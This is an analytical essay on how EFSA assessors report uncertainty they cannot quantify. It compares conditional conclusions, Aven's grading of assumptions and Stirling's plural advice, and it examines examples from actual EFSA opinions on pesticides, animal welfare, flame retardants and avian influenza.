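A traditional follower of Savage would still insist on a single number, and Benford and colleagues acknowledge that this school does not accept ranges. But many people don't choose as Savage's rules require. One exception Cooke mentions is a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn has 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another has 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability fits this preference, because red and black would each have to be less than 50% likely in the second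 urn, but their probabilities must add up to 100%.

Cooke regards such choices as errors, and cites MacCrimmon's 1968 finding that business executives willingly corrected choices that broke the rules once made aware of them. The economists Heal and Millner (2015) question whether it is necessarily rational to express beliefs about the consequences of climate policy as one probability distribution. If it isn't, an assessor who refuses to give a number for the beer is not making an error.

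Cooke's better answer to the charge of guesswork is to test the experts. They give probabilities for many questions whose answers can be checked, and about nine in ten of the things they call 90% likely should happen. He finds an early form of this idea in Knight, who noticed that people judge a businessman's estimates by his record in all sorts of situations. A good record is a reason to trust an expert's numbers on similar questions, but it is a much weaker reason to trust a number for the beer if the expert had some evidence about everything in the test and has none about beer.

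Another problem is whose number to use. Cooke stresses that subjective probabilities belong to individuals. Under certain conditions, people who start with different probabilities will come to agree as they observe the same events, but nobody has observed the beer. Five assessors could give five different figures and have no reason to move closer together. Benford and colleagues rightly consider such disagreement useful to decision-makers, but an official who receives figures from 2% to 90% learns little more than that the probability is unknown.

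EFSA's position lies between the two views. Benford and colleagues accept Savage's theory but concede that an assessor may be unable to apply it even to a perfectly clear question. In the guidance, they require every expert judgement to be based on evidence and reasoning. Savage's theory has no such requirement, since people can bet on anything, however little they know about it. EFSA in effect uses betting to explain what a probability means, but adds its own rule about when an assessor may state one.

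This concession allows conditional conclusions, but it need not apply often. Assessors usually know something about an uncertainty, and in some pesticide opinions EFSA has included every uncertainty it identified in one probability.

### When a range of 0–100% makes the whole assessment inconclusive

Assessors can reach a firm conclusion even when they have no idea about one source of uncertainty. They could not say how probable it was that washing removes half of the pesticide from spinach, but this did not affect their conclusion. Their uncertainty about the tea would not affect it either if they knew that the tea could add only 0.1 mg a day and that intake from the spinach was far enough below the limit to allow for that amount.

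The assessment becomes inconclusive when a source they cannot judge could change the answer completely. The untested tea can do this. Let A be the assumption that the tea contains none of the pesticide. Then

P(over limit) = P(over limit if A) × P(A) + P(over limit if not A) × P(not A)

The assessors know only that the first term on the right is less than 3%. They have no figure for the probability of A or for what happens if A is false, so the total could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, which is "inconclusive" on EFSA's scale.

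The assessors could also write "less than 3%, if the tea contains none of the pesticide". The two reports reflect the same knowledge, and the overall probability is unknown in both. But from the conditional report, the official also learns that the spinach is unlikely to be a problem and that testing the tea could settle most of the question. How much the conditional report adds depends on the part the assessors could quantify. If the spinach alone had a 5–90% probability of taking people over the limit, the official would lose little by reading only that the assessors could not conclude.

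## The views that assumptions should be graded, or advice given in several conditional versions

An official who reads "less than 3%, if the tea contains none of the pesticide" knows what the assessors assumed, but not how much to worry about that assumption. EFSA's rule allows the assessors to address this only if they are willing to give a probability. Some risk researchers agree that assessors cannot quantify everything, but think they can still tell an official more. The Norwegian risk scientist Terje Aven wants assessors to grade their assumptions by how dangerous it is to rely on them. Andy Stirling, in *Keep it complex* (2010), wants them to show how the answer changes from one reasonable assumption to another.

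### Strength of knowledge

Aven shares EFSA's view that a probability expresses what somebody believes, given what they know. He thinks the probability is incomplete without a description of that knowledge. In Aven (2010), a description of risk has five parts: the events that could start an accident (such as a leak), their consequences, the uncertainty about both, the probabilities, and the background knowledge behind the probabilities, including any assumptions.

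Because of the last part, the assessor who guessed 50% for the untested beer would have to add that her knowledge was weak, but the colleague who had tested 1,000 batches would not.

Some of this knowledge goes unstated. *Assumptions in quantitative risk assessments* gives the example of people who judge an event's probability directly while tacitly relying on a belief about how the system works. On this view, every probability is conditional on assumptions, whether or not anyone has listed them, much as in EFSA's general conditionality.

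In 2009 Flage and Aven proposed four criteria for the strength of knowledge: how realistic the assumptions are, how much reliable data there is, how well people understand the process, and whether experts agree. Khorsandi and Aven later added the competence of the experts. In *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment*, Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues turn the five criteria into a score. Experts rate each one from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong) and take a weighted average. Understanding gets 42% of the weight, agreement and competence 16% each, and data and realism 13% each. An average of up to 1.6 counts as weak knowledge, and one above 2.3 as strong.

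### Grading an assumption about floods

In 2013 Aven coined the term "assumption deviation risk" for the risk that reality departs from an assumption. To assess it, analysts judge how far reality might depart from the assumption, how likely that is, what the consequences would be, and how strong the knowledge behind these judgements is. This goes further than an ordinary sensitivity analysis, which mostly examines the consequences. In 2016 Berner and Flage used similar considerations to sort uncertain assumptions into six classes, with advice on how to treat each class in the assessment. They later added advice for managers who have to control the risk.

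Bani-Mustafa and colleagues reduce the result to three grades. They tried their method on ten assumptions in the French electricity company EDF's model of flooding at a nuclear power plant. One assumption concerns floods bigger than any on record. Engineers estimate how likely such floods are by fitting a curve to measured river flows and extending it to larger ones. They assume that the extended curve gives the right probability.

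| Question | Answer for the flood curve |
|---|---|
| What kind of assumption is it? | Best judgement, neither optimistic nor cautious |
| Which number in the model depends on it? | The probability of a flood that cuts off the plant's outside power supply |
| How likely is it to be wrong? | 50% |
| How far off do the experts think it could be? | The true probability is 50% higher than assumed |
| How strong is the knowledge behind these judgements? | Strong |
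| How far off can it be before the plant exceeds its safety limit? | 24% |
| What grade does it get? | Very critical |

"Strong" here describes the experts' grounds for doubting the curve. The 24% is the margin, which analysts calculate from the model. If *p* is the assumed probability of the flood, they look for the margin *μ* at which

risk calculated with (1 + *μ*) × *p* = safety limit

The experts think the true probability could be 50% higher than assumed, well beyond the 24% margin, so the analysts have to examine the assumption further and justify it.

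An assumption can also be harmless even if it is almost certainly false. In another example from the same paper, experts are 90% sure that an assumption is wrong, but they think it is off by only 20%, well within the 60% margin. Their knowledge is strong, so the assumption gets the lowest grade, "not critical".

Four of the ten assumptions are graded "very critical" and two "not critical". The other four, in the middle grade, are all deliberately cautious, such as the assumption that equipment fails as soon as water reaches its base. When analysts compare a plant with a safety limit, this caution only makes the plant look worse than it is. But it can mislead someone choosing between two designs. If the analysts were more cautious about the safer design, it could look like the more dangerous one.

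The flood study shows how the method works, but it is poor evidence that the grades are reliable. Bani-Mustafa and colleagues set the safety limit artificially, for illustration, so we can learn little about the real plant from the grades. Some of the figures also look wrong. For example, the study assumes that a flood is certain to clog the cooling system, but lists the true value as 90% higher, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

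The 24% margin for the flood event is doubtful too. The model contains five combinations of failures that lead to an accident. Loss of cooling through clogging, which the study gives a margin of 35%, is part of all five, while the flood event is part of only one. Raising the probability of the flood by a given percentage therefore cannot raise the total risk more than raising the probability of clogging by the same percentage, so the flood's margin should be at least 35%. An official told only that the flood curve was "very critical" could not notice this problem.

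### Whether a grade is a vague probability

Benford and colleagues object to grading scales in general, for much the same reason they object to the word "negligible". In this method, "not critical" means that people can trust the assumption and base decisions on it, which is partly a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The method also puts any assumption with up to a 20% chance of being wrong in its lowest band of doubt. A nuclear regulator might consider 20% rather high, but could not tell from the band that the chance was 20%.

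An official also learns less from the grade than from the judgements behind it. The experts gave a 50% probability that the flood curve was wrong, and thought it could be wrong by enough to take the plant over its limit. If they are right about the size of the error, and the rest of the model is correct, there is about a 50% probability that the plant exceeds the limit. An official can weigh that probability against the cost of higher flood walls, but would find it hard to do the same with a grade of "very critical".

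Another difficulty is how to combine grades. Benford and colleagues know of no rigorous theory behind qualitative methods, and they question whether it makes sense to take the median of several such scores. The weighted average for strength of knowledge has a similar problem. Suppose one team understands floods very well but scores 1 on everything else, while another scores 3 on everything except its understanding of floods, which is weak. Their averages are

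0.42 × 3 + 0.58 × 1 = 1.84

0.42 × 1 + 0.58 × 3 = 2.16

Both teams have "moderate" knowledge, although one needs data and the other needs a better theory. Benford and colleagues point out that more evidence does not always reduce uncertainty, because a new study can reveal a problem that nobody had considered.

The best answer from those who favor grading assumptions is that an official who sees only a probability cannot tell whether it rests on decades of records or on a guess. An analyst who made the decision herself could draw on everything she knew about where the number came from. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) discuss the position that "probability is perfect", and the need for a framework that reflects the separation between analysts and decision-makers.

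EFSA can meet part of this need by having assessors give a wider range when their evidence is weaker. An official can then see that a range of 5–95% reflects weaker evidence than one of 45–55%, but cannot tell from the width alone whether data are missing or experts disagree. Benford and colleagues accept that scales for evidence and agreement can help assessors reach a probability, but object to using the scales alone as a measure of uncertainty. Aven does not propose that, since his description of risk also includes the probability, so the two sides disagree less on this point than their different terms suggest.

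Grading is least useful when EFSA's assessors cannot quantify an uncertainty, which is when they most need help. If they cannot say how likely it is that the herbal tea contains pesticide, or how much it might contain, they cannot make two of the judgements the grade depends on. Bani-Mustafa and colleagues also leave out any assumption that analysts cannot express as a change in the model's numbers, including those about the model's structure.

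The margin, however, requires no judgement about how likely the assumption is to be wrong. Suppose the assessors were practically certain that nobody gets more than 0.6 mg of the pesticide a day from spinach. They could then report that tea would have to add more than 0.4 mg to take anyone over the 1 mg limit. This would not break EFSA's ban on describing the size of an unquantified uncertainty, because the margin does not depend on how much pesticide the tea actually contains. The official could also use the margin to work out how sensitive a laboratory test needs to be. The margin would be a sensible addition to EFSA's list of what assessors must report about such an uncertainty.

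### Stirling's four conditions

Aven's grades still lead to one assessment with notes on its weak points. Stirling doubts that experts should offer a single assessment at all when knowledge is poor. He distinguishes four conditions, according to how well people understand what could happen and how likely it is:

| | Possibilities well understood | Possibilities disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
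| **Probabilities well understood** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Probabilities poorly understood** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Road and airline accidents usually fall under risk, because crashes are clearly defined and there are plenty of statistics on them. Stirling uses "uncertainty" in Knight's narrow sense, for cases like the tea, where assessors know what could happen but have no basis for a probability.

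Under ambiguity, experts disagree about what to ask or what to count as harm. One expert may ask whether a genetically modified crop is safe, and another whether it is worse than what farmers grow now. They could agree on all the facts and both answer "no", but the first answer sounds like a reason to ban the crop and the second like a reason to allow it.

Ignorance covers what nobody has thought to assess. Stirling's examples include the halogenated hydrocarbons that damaged the ozone layer. They seemed inert and harmless, and ozone damage was not on the formal list of possible risks when dissenting scientists gave early warnings of it.

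Stirling accepts ordinary risk assessment for the first condition. He complains that advisers also use it for the other three, partly because politicians want a single "science-based" answer that they can use to justify a decision and can blame if the decision goes wrong.

He supports this with 63 studies of what different energy technologies cost society through damage to health and the environment. Many of the studies give tiny uncertainty ranges or none. Yet their results differ by many orders of magnitude, and the ranges for different technologies overlap so much that an official could use them to defend almost any ranking. Some of the spread may come from studies that counted different kinds of damage, but an official who read only one study would not know that the choice mattered.

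### One question with three answers

Stirling recommends advice that is "plural and conditional". Experts would give several reasonable interpretations of the evidence and state the assumptions, values or interests behind each. For people who eat spinach and drink the untested tea, the advice could look like this:

| Assumption about the tea | Why someone might make it | Probability of exceeding 1 mg a day |
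|---|---|---|
| It contains none of the pesticide | Growers do not spray the herb | Less than 3% |
| It adds 0.1 mg a day | Spray drifts over from nearby fields | Less than 5% |
| It adds more than 1 mg a day | Growers spray the herb, and drying concentrates the residue | 100% |

The middle row also depends on a judgement about the spinach. If the tea supplies 0.1 mg, people exceed the limit when they get more than 0.9 mg from 200 g of spinach, which means the leaves contain more than 4.5 mg/kg. The table is based on the assumption that the assessors put the probability of this below 5%.

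Under EFSA's rule, assessors would normally choose one assumption about the tea and publish only the row for it. An official who gets all three rows also learns that a trace of pesticide in the tea would hardly matter, and that a large amount would settle the question without further work on spinach.

Stirling argues that giving advice in several conditional versions is practical, and points to the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which reports its members' different recommendations and their reasons. The comparison is imperfect because the committee's members vote on the interest rate themselves, while an EFSA panel cannot turn its members' different views into a decision by voting.

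Stirling's own experience is closer to EFSA's situation. In 1999 Unilever paid for a study in which he and colleagues used "multicriteria mapping" to compare what leading science advisers thought about GM crops. Each adviser scored the options and weighted the criteria, and the researchers mapped how the ranking changed with the adviser's point of view. Civil servants told Stirling that the results would be "absolutely no use" for policy, but the minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them. This is one minister's reaction, reported by an inventor of plural advice, so it shows little more than that not every politician wants a single answer.

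He also sat on the British government's 2003 scientific review of GM crops, which set out gaps in knowledge and differences of opinion. He thought supporters and critics of the technology worked together better because neither side had to win. But the review's minutes recorded covert attempts to damage his career. In 2010 he wrote that nobody had repeated the review's approach.

### EFSA's reply to Stirling

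Benford and colleagues replied to Stirling by name eight years after his essay. They dispute his reading of Knight and argue that his four conditions describe individual sources of uncertainty rather than whole assessments. On this view, the untested tea is no reason to stop using probability for the spinach. The correction is fair, and plural advice can accommodate it, since every row of the table above contains a probability.

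When a question is ambiguous, for example because "safe" could mean two things, EFSA's assessors ask the decision-makers which meaning they intend. This leaves a political choice with the people accountable for it, as Stirling also wants. However, he wants readers to see how the answer depends on that choice, and they cannot see this if the assessors answer only the agreed question.

Many of the methods Stirling recommends involve stakeholders or weigh values as well as evidence. Benford and colleagues say these methods lie outside EFSA's remit, which is scientific assessment by independent experts. EFSA can report what it could not quantify, and others can then decide whether to consult more widely.

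That reply explains what EFSA is allowed to do but does not show that officials are better off with one answer. It is also not an objection to the table about the tea, where the rows differ only in a factual assumption. EFSA's assessors could publish such a table without consulting stakeholders. Benford and colleagues already recommend simple calculations with alternative assumptions to help judge overall uncertainty, and EFSA has a procedure for publishing minority opinions when its experts cannot agree.

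EFSA's argument about vague probabilities is harder for Stirling to answer. An assessor drawing up the table must decide which assumptions are reasonable enough to include. If she leaves out the possibility that the tea adds 50 mg a day, she presumably finds it less believable than the three she included, and EFSA would want her to say how much less. If she cannot rank the possibilities at all, she has no principled way to stop adding rows. An official may also assume the three rows are equally likely, or choose the middle one as a compromise, although the assessor has given no grounds for either.

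Stirling's approach can partly avoid this problem, because some decision rules do not use probabilities. For example, an official can choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, or the one that would cause the least regret whichever assumption turned out to be true. But these rules still depend on which assumptions are in the table. Adding a row that assumes 50 mg of pesticide in the tea could change the worst outcome, and so could change the decision.

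Reporting several answers also lets interested parties choose among them. STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* warns that apparently simple probabilities can differ greatly under contrasting assumptions, so people with a stake have strong incentives to pick the assumptions that suit them. A tea importer would quote the first row of the table, while a campaigner against pesticides would quote the last. Stirling concedes that plural advice is also open to such pressure, but he thinks it makes the pressure easier to see. If EFSA had published only the first row, with its assumption stated, the campaigner could still challenge the assumption, but would have to work out what difference it made.

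## How EFSA's panels have handled what they could not quantify

Under EFSA's rule, a panel can include an uncertainty in its probability, state an assumption about it, or report that it cannot conclude. EFSA announced in *New uncertainty approach to make advice 'more transparent and robust'* that it would apply the rule to its general scientific work from autumn 2018 and deal with regulated products separately. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often panels have chosen each option since. Individual opinions show how panels apply the rule, but not how common any practice is.

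### One probability for pesticide residues

People eat residues of many pesticides at once, and several of them may harm the body in the same way. EFSA's assessors compare people's combined intake with doses that caused no harm in animal studies. They divide the harmless dose by the intake to get the margin of exposure, so a margin of 100 means people take in a hundredth of the harmless dose. In 2018 the EU member states agreed to consider regulatory action if the margin was below 100 at the 99.9th percentile of exposure, a level that one person in 1,000 exceeds.

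The member states added their own condition, that the assumptions behind the margin be sufficiently conservative. The assessors estimated the probability that the true margin was above 100, so officials could see how much protection the cautious assumptions gave rather than just being told that they were conservative.

Anagnostopoulos, Anastassiadou and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides*, studied pesticides that can cause malformations of the head and face in unborn children. They used food surveys and residue tests to simulate the exposure of women of childbearing age in 14 European populations. For skeletal malformations, the median estimate of the margin for Irish women was 73.5, below the threshold.

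This simulation allowed for the limited number of people and food samples in the data, but not for most other problems. The experts identified 40 sources of uncertainty in all. They then had to judge how probable a margin below 100 would be if someone could quantify all of these and include them in the model. They worked in three steps:

1. They judged how far each source could raise or lower the margin for German women, whom they used as the reference population.
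2. They combined these judgements in a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a possible value for each judgement and calculates the result.
3. They allowed for dependence between the sources and for differences between Germany and the other populations.

The experts were more than 90% certain that the margin for Irish women was above 100. If they are right, the true margin is at least 1.36 times the simulation's median estimate of 73.5. They had reasons to expect the simulation to underestimate the margin. For example, the scarcity of data on how much of a pesticide survives food processing tends to make the estimate too small. Other gaps make it too large, such as the omission of some of the substances that pesticides break down into.

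An official can use "more than 90%" much more easily than a margin of 73.5 and a list of 40 problems. But this reassuring answer depends on the experts' judgement that the cautious assumptions outweigh the omissions, because the simulation alone gave the opposite answer.

The experts also reported less reassuring probabilities. Because the malformations are severe and irreversible, they considered a stricter margin of 500 as well. They gave a 33–66% probability that the margin was above 500 in most populations, and only 5–33% in Germany. Their figure for a second group of malformations, which affect the soft tissue of the head and the neural tube, is harder to accept. They reported 100% certainty that the margin was above 100 in every population. The lowest median estimate was 534, so the simulation would have to be wrong by a factor of more than five for the margin to be below 100. That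 may be very improbable, but a subjective probability of 100% means it is impossible, so the experts presumably rounded the figure.

*Cumulative dietary risk assessment of chronic acetylcholinesterase inhibition by residues of pesticides* (Anastassiadou, Choi and colleagues, 2021) had used the same approach for 47 pesticides that block an enzyme in the nervous system. The median estimate of the margin was below 100 in eight of ten populations. Six toxicologists and six exposure experts considered 35 sources of uncertainty and concluded that the margin was above 100 in all ten, "with varying degrees of certainty". Their certainty was over 90% for two adult populations but only 50–90% for French children, and at 50% the margin is as likely to be below 100 as above it. The probability that the margin is above 100 in all ten populations cannot be higher than the probability for French children.

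These experts noted that they could not address whether other substances also disable the enzyme, through oxidative stress. Under EFSA's rule, their probabilities are therefore conditional on an assumption about those substances, probably that they have no effect on the enzyme. But in the summary, Anastassiadou and colleagues present the probabilities as accounting for every uncertainty the experts identified, and mention oxidative stress separately afterwards.

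EFSA's panels excluded damage to the developing brain from the question because the data were lacking when EFSA first grouped these pesticides. The question covered only the enzyme in red blood cells, so the panels did not need to make their answer conditional on anything about brain development. An official worried about children's nervous systems still needs to know that the 50–90% figure for French children does not cover such damage.

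### Probabilities from judgement alone

Panels can include every uncertainty without calculating the final probability. In *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2-year compulsory intensified monitoring of atypical scrapie*, Arnold, Ru and colleagues (2021) assessed whether this brain disease of sheep and goats is contagious. They ran 10,000 simulations in which it was contagious and 10,000 in which it was not, and counted how many came within 15 cases of the number vets had found. The count was 1,578 for the non-contagious simulations and 132 for the contagious ones.

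Someone who started with even odds and trusted the simulations completely would conclude that the disease was about 92% likely to be non-contagious:

1,578 / (1,578 + 132) ≈ 0.92

The experts agreed on a range of only 50–66% because they had doubts about the model and another analysis gave weak evidence the other way. In that analysis, the disease was 1.56 times as common in flocks that had already had a case as in other flocks, although the 95% confidence interval (0.96–2.51) included 1, which would mean no difference. Reporting the simulation result with a list of caveats would have left officials to guess how much the caveats mattered. The experts made that judgement themselves by giving a range, although nobody can trace exactly how they got to it from the evidence.

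A judgement of this kind can count the same uncertainty twice. In *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health related to the presence of bisphenol A (BPA) in foodstuffs* (2023), the experts guarded against this by removing from their list the uncertainties they had already taken into account. They added new ones from the public consultation, then revised their earlier probability by judgement.

Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare of broilers on farm*, used a simpler method for chickens kept for meat. Each expert rated their certainty in a conclusion as more than 50%, 66–100% or 90–100%, and the group then discussed the ratings and agreed on one. They were 66–100% certain that 11 kg of birds per square metre is the highest density at which lack of space does not affect the chickens' feet, walking and natural behaviour.

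The three ranges are easy to use, but all of them start at 50% or higher. An expert who thinks a conclusion is only 30% likely has no range to choose, so the panel would have to rewrite or drop the conclusion. Nielsen and colleagues also limited their uncertainty analysis to data collection and information sources. If the experts did not consider possible faults in the methods, their 66–100% range is conditional on the methods being sound.

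EFSA's animal welfare experts have limited the work by giving probabilities for only some of their conclusions. In *Welfare of pigs on farm* (2022), they also chose from three set probability ranges, but only for the summary conclusions. In *Welfare of domestic birds and rabbits transported in containers* (2022), they selected key conclusions that officials might act on, mostly those with a numerical threshold, and rephrased them as well-defined questions. This puts the effort where it is most useful, but leaves the other conclusions without a probability.

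### Very wide ranges, and a dispute about roses

A panel can give a range even when it knows very little. In *Risk assessment of Citripestis sagittiferella for the EU* (2023), EFSA's plant health panel estimated how often a citrus moth from South-East Asia would start a new population in Europe after arriving in imported fruit. The median estimate was just under ten times a year, with a 90% interval from once in 180 years to 1,300 times a year, a more than 200,000-fold difference. Officials can still use the result to compare options, because the panel estimated that chilling the fruit after harvest would reduce the median to about once in 100 years.

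Giving a range does not prevent disputes about the assumptions behind it. In November 2025 BuRO, the risk assessment office of the Dutch food safety authority, criticised three of the panel's assessments, including one of a moth that arrives in cut roses. BuRO calculated that the proportion of infested roses was 98 times lower than the panel had estimated. Baptista, Berlin and colleagues (2026), in *Response to a report published by the Office for Risk Assessment*, replied for the panel that BuRO had wrongly assumed the same infestation rate in every consignment. They compared BuRO's rate with the results of 20,967 inspections, each of 400 roses:

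| Insects found in the sample | Samples expected at BuRO's rate | Samples observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 187 | 167 |
| 2 | 1 | 32 |
| 3 | 0 | 18 |

The insects clearly occur in clusters, which is a good reason to object to a single rate, but this does not show that the panel's own rate is right. The observed total is 285 insects in about 8.4 million roses, or one per 29,000. For consignments where inspectors found nothing in the sample, the panel had estimated an average infestation rate of 0.4%, or one rose in 250. Inspectors may miss some insects, and the experts lowered the estimate before using it, so these figures alone do not establish how much too high it was.

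Baptista and colleagues kept the panel's estimate. They added that a lower rate would reduce the number of moths but would not change the conclusion that moths can enter the EU on roses. Officials deciding how strictly to inspect roses would still want to know the risk under each assumption, which the panel could have shown by publishing the result for both rates.

### Declining to conclude

Baptista and colleagues also wrote that assessors with a mandate must deliver an assessment despite gaps in the data. An assessment can still leave some questions open, as other EFSA panels have done.

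In 2025 the European Commission was considering whether to regulate or phase out fur farming, and had asked EFSA whether farmers could prevent or substantially reduce the main welfare problems of mink, foxes, raccoon dogs and chinchillas, for instance in the cages they use now. Nielsen, Álvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, concluded that farmers could do neither for most of the problems, but did not know about others. For example, they could not say whether selective breeding and better feeding would prevent the bent feet and other disorders that make it hard for Arctic foxes to walk.

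The experts did no uncertainty analysis where the outcome was inconclusive. They named the research that would help with the foxes' feet, which is one of the things EFSA wants assessors to report about a gap. But officials cannot tell whether the experts thought prevention was 40% likely or had no idea how likely it was, and these could justify different decisions about whether to wait for the research.

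The question may have been part of the difficulty. The Commission had not defined "substantial" mitigation, and the experts took it to mean measures that markedly reduce how often or how severely animals suffer. That definition fails the betting test, because two people could watch the same foxes and disagree about whether the reduction was marked. If the experts had asked whether better breeding would halve the number of foxes with bent feet within ten years, they might have been able to give at least a probability bound.

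For raccoon dogs, Nielsen and colleagues wrote that it was unknown whether farmers could prevent or substantially reduce walking disorders, but that measures proposed for foxes could "likely" be used. EFSA's rule does not let assessors use such words for an uncertainty they have not quantified. On EFSA's scale, "likely" means a probability of 66–90%, so the experts either had a probability they could have reported or used the word loosely.

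Knutsen, Åkesson and colleagues (2026), in *Update of the risk assessment on emerging and novel brominated flame retardants*, had to assess 27 chemicals that manufacturers add to products to make them burn less easily. They gave probabilities only where they reached a conclusion. They could not decide whether 19 of the chemicals were genotoxic (able to damage genetic material), and they could assess the risk from food for only three. They were 66–90% certain that the chemical DBDPE raises no health concern, and at least 90% certain of every other conclusion.

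A panel that gives no probability when it is unsure will mostly publish high probabilities, however much it does not know. The fact that most conclusions are at least 90% certain therefore partly reflects which questions the panel answered, and an official who reads it might overestimate how well the risks as a whole are understood.

In at least one case, Knutsen and colleagues could have given officials something more useful than no conclusion. They estimated that children with high exposure to the flame retardant HBB take in up to 0.67 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day. They could not compare this with a dose from animal studies because the toxicity data were insufficient. For another flame retardant, BEH-TEBP, they had decided that a margin of 1,500 was enough for effects other than cancer. If the same margin were enough for HBB, the comparison dose would have to be at least

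1,500 × 0.67 ≈ 1,000 nanograms per kilogram a day

The panel could therefore have reported that HBB raises no concern about effects other than cancer if that dose is at least 1,000 nanograms and a margin of 1,500 is enough. Officials would then know what a toxicity study needed to find, but not whether HBB was safe. The panel might also want a larger margin because the HBB data are so poor.

### Conclusions that leave out part of the question

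Knutsen and colleagues limited their conclusion about BEH-TEBP to effects other than cancer, because nobody had tested whether it causes cancer and they could not tell whether it was genotoxic. For the effects they could assess, they multiplied the usual safety factor of 100 by 3 because the animal studies had not found a harmless dose, and by 5 because of other weaknesses in the studies, which gave a required margin of 1,500. Rats in the key study had received a mixture of BEH-TEBP and another flame retardant, so the assessors cautiously attributed all the harm to BEH-TEBP.

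This conclusion covers only effects other than cancer, so it is not conditional on whether BEH-TEBP causes cancer. But an official who wants to know whether the food is safe has to make an assumption about cancer. The panel makes clear in the summary that its conclusion excludes cancer, but in the abstract it says only that dietary exposure to BEH-TEBP and two other flame retardants "does not raise a health concern". Someone who reads only the abstract would accept the assumption about cancer without knowing it.

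EFSA's contaminants panel had done something similar in *Risks for animal and human health related to the presence of polychlorinated naphthalenes (PCNs) in feed and food* (2024). It had so little evidence on whether these industrial pollutants are genotoxic that it could neither reach a conclusion nor usefully quantify the uncertainty. For other effects, the margins were so large that even substantial uncertainties would hardly affect the conclusion. The panel reported at least 99% certainty that current dietary exposure to one group of PCNs, the hexaCNs, "would not raise a health concern". That is reasonable for the effects it assessed, but it holds for health in general only if the hexaCNs are not genotoxic or do too little genetic damage to matter. The panel could not give a probability for that condition.

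### Assumptions in the uncertainty tables

It is harder to find a panel that says outright that its conclusion is conditional. *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* (Jeger, Bragard and colleagues, 2018) repeats the instructions for doing so from EFSA's general guidance for assessors of plant pests, including the ban on words that imply size or likelihood.

In several opinions on animal disease, the panel instead lists its assumptions among the sources of uncertainty. *Scientific Opinion on the assessment of the control measures of the category A diseases of Animal Health Law* (2021) covers African swine fever, and *Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2021) is a companion opinion on bird flu. In December 2025 EFSA published *Risk of infection of dairy cattle in the EU with highly pathogenic avian influenza virus*, about B3.13, a strain of bird flu that had infected cows in the United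 States.

| Subject | What the panel assumed or lacked | What it wrote about the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Swine fever | All the pigs in a group mix evenly | Sampling could be more or less effective than estimated |
| Swine fever | Virus tests detect every infectious pig, and blood tests every recovered one | Sampling could be more or less effective than estimated |
| Bird flu | Data on how the virus spreads came only from chickens and ducks | The effect is unclear if other species spread the virus |
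| Bird flu in cows | B3.13 behaves like other strains in poultry, and alike in all the bird species considered | The estimated rate of arrival is uncertain |
| Bird flu in cows | Farms keep cattle and poultry separately | The estimated rate of arrival is uncertain |

All these entries comply with the ban. In the bird flu entry, the panel follows EFSA's advice especially closely by saying plainly that it does not know the effect.

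The entry on tests for swine fever complies with the ban but is misleading. No test can detect more than all infected pigs, so assuming perfect tests can only make sampling look more effective than it is. If a test misses one infected pig in ten, inspectors whose sample includes only one infected pig will miss the disease one time in ten. The panel could have told officials the direction of the error without estimating its size, and EFSA's rule requires assessors to do this.

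Elsewhere in the same table, the panel hinted at the size of an uncertainty. It had found only nine studies of how long farmers take to suspect swine fever, but added that these were all recent and came from several countries. The panel broke no explicit rule, since it was describing the evidence, but the remark also suggests that the gap is not very serious. If the panel believed that, it should have tried to give a probability.

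None of these entries links the assumption to a result. In a conditional conclusion about the cows, the panel would give the estimated risk and state that it holds if B3.13 behaves in European birds as other strains do and if farms keep cattle and poultry apart. Officials could then ask how many farms keep both. The panel named these assumptions but left officials to work out which results depended on them.

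A panel can also make its conclusion conditional on a whole model. In *Vaccination of poultry against highly pathogenic avian influenza* (2024), EFSA's experts listed the uncertainties in their data and methods but did not quantify the impact of those uncertainties. They simulated outbreaks on farms with vaccinated birds. For most of the monitoring plans, they calculated the share of simulated outbreaks in which the plan had a more than 99% probability of detecting the virus. They used this share as a proxy for their certainty and called a plan effective only if the share was over 95%.

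The share measures how the plan performs across different outbreaks if the model is correct, but it does not cover doubts about the model. If vaccinated birds spread the virus more slowly than the experts assumed, every simulated outbreak contains the same mistake, and running more simulations will not reveal it. The experts' "certainty" is therefore conditional on the model. They could have reported it as "over 95%, if the virus spreads in vaccinated flocks as we assumed", or lowered the figure to allow for doubt about that assumption.

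*Risks for animal health related to the presence of ergot alkaloids in feed* (2024) gives the clearest conditional answers, although the panel did not label them as conditional. Ergot alkaloids are poisons from a fungus that grows on cereals. The panel used model diets because the EU has no comprehensive database of what farmers feed their animals. Based on those diets, it was 90–95% certain that ergot alkaloids raise a health concern for pigs, but based on tests of commercial compound feed, it was 90–95% certain that the risk to pigs is low.

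The two answers cannot both be true of the same pigs eating the same feed, so each must be conditional on what the pigs eat. By reporting both, the panel showed officials that they first need to find out which dataset better represents what farmers feed their pigs. Averaging the two answers into a probability near 50% would have hidden why they differed.

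## Whether a conditional conclusion helps the person who must decide

An official who learns that pigs face little risk if they eat commercial compound feed must still decide without knowing what the pigs eat. Every conditional conclusion has this limitation. How much the conclusion helps depends on what the official knows about the condition, and can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### What follows from a risk of 2%

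The formula for the spinach and the tea applies to any harm X and any assumption A. If X happens, it happens either with A true or with A false, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that A is true and X happens is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of X if A is true, which statisticians write as P(X | A). Treating the second term in the same way gives

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × (1 − P(A))

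In a conditional conclusion, the assessors supply only P(X | A). Suppose it is 2%. The official's own knowledge then sets the limits on P(X):

| What the official knows | Lowest P(X) | Highest P(X) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about A | 0% | 100% |
| A is at least 90% probable | 1.8% | 11.8% |
| The harm is no less likely if A is false | 2% | 100% |
| A is at least 90% probable, and the harm is no less likely if A is false | 2% | 11.8% |

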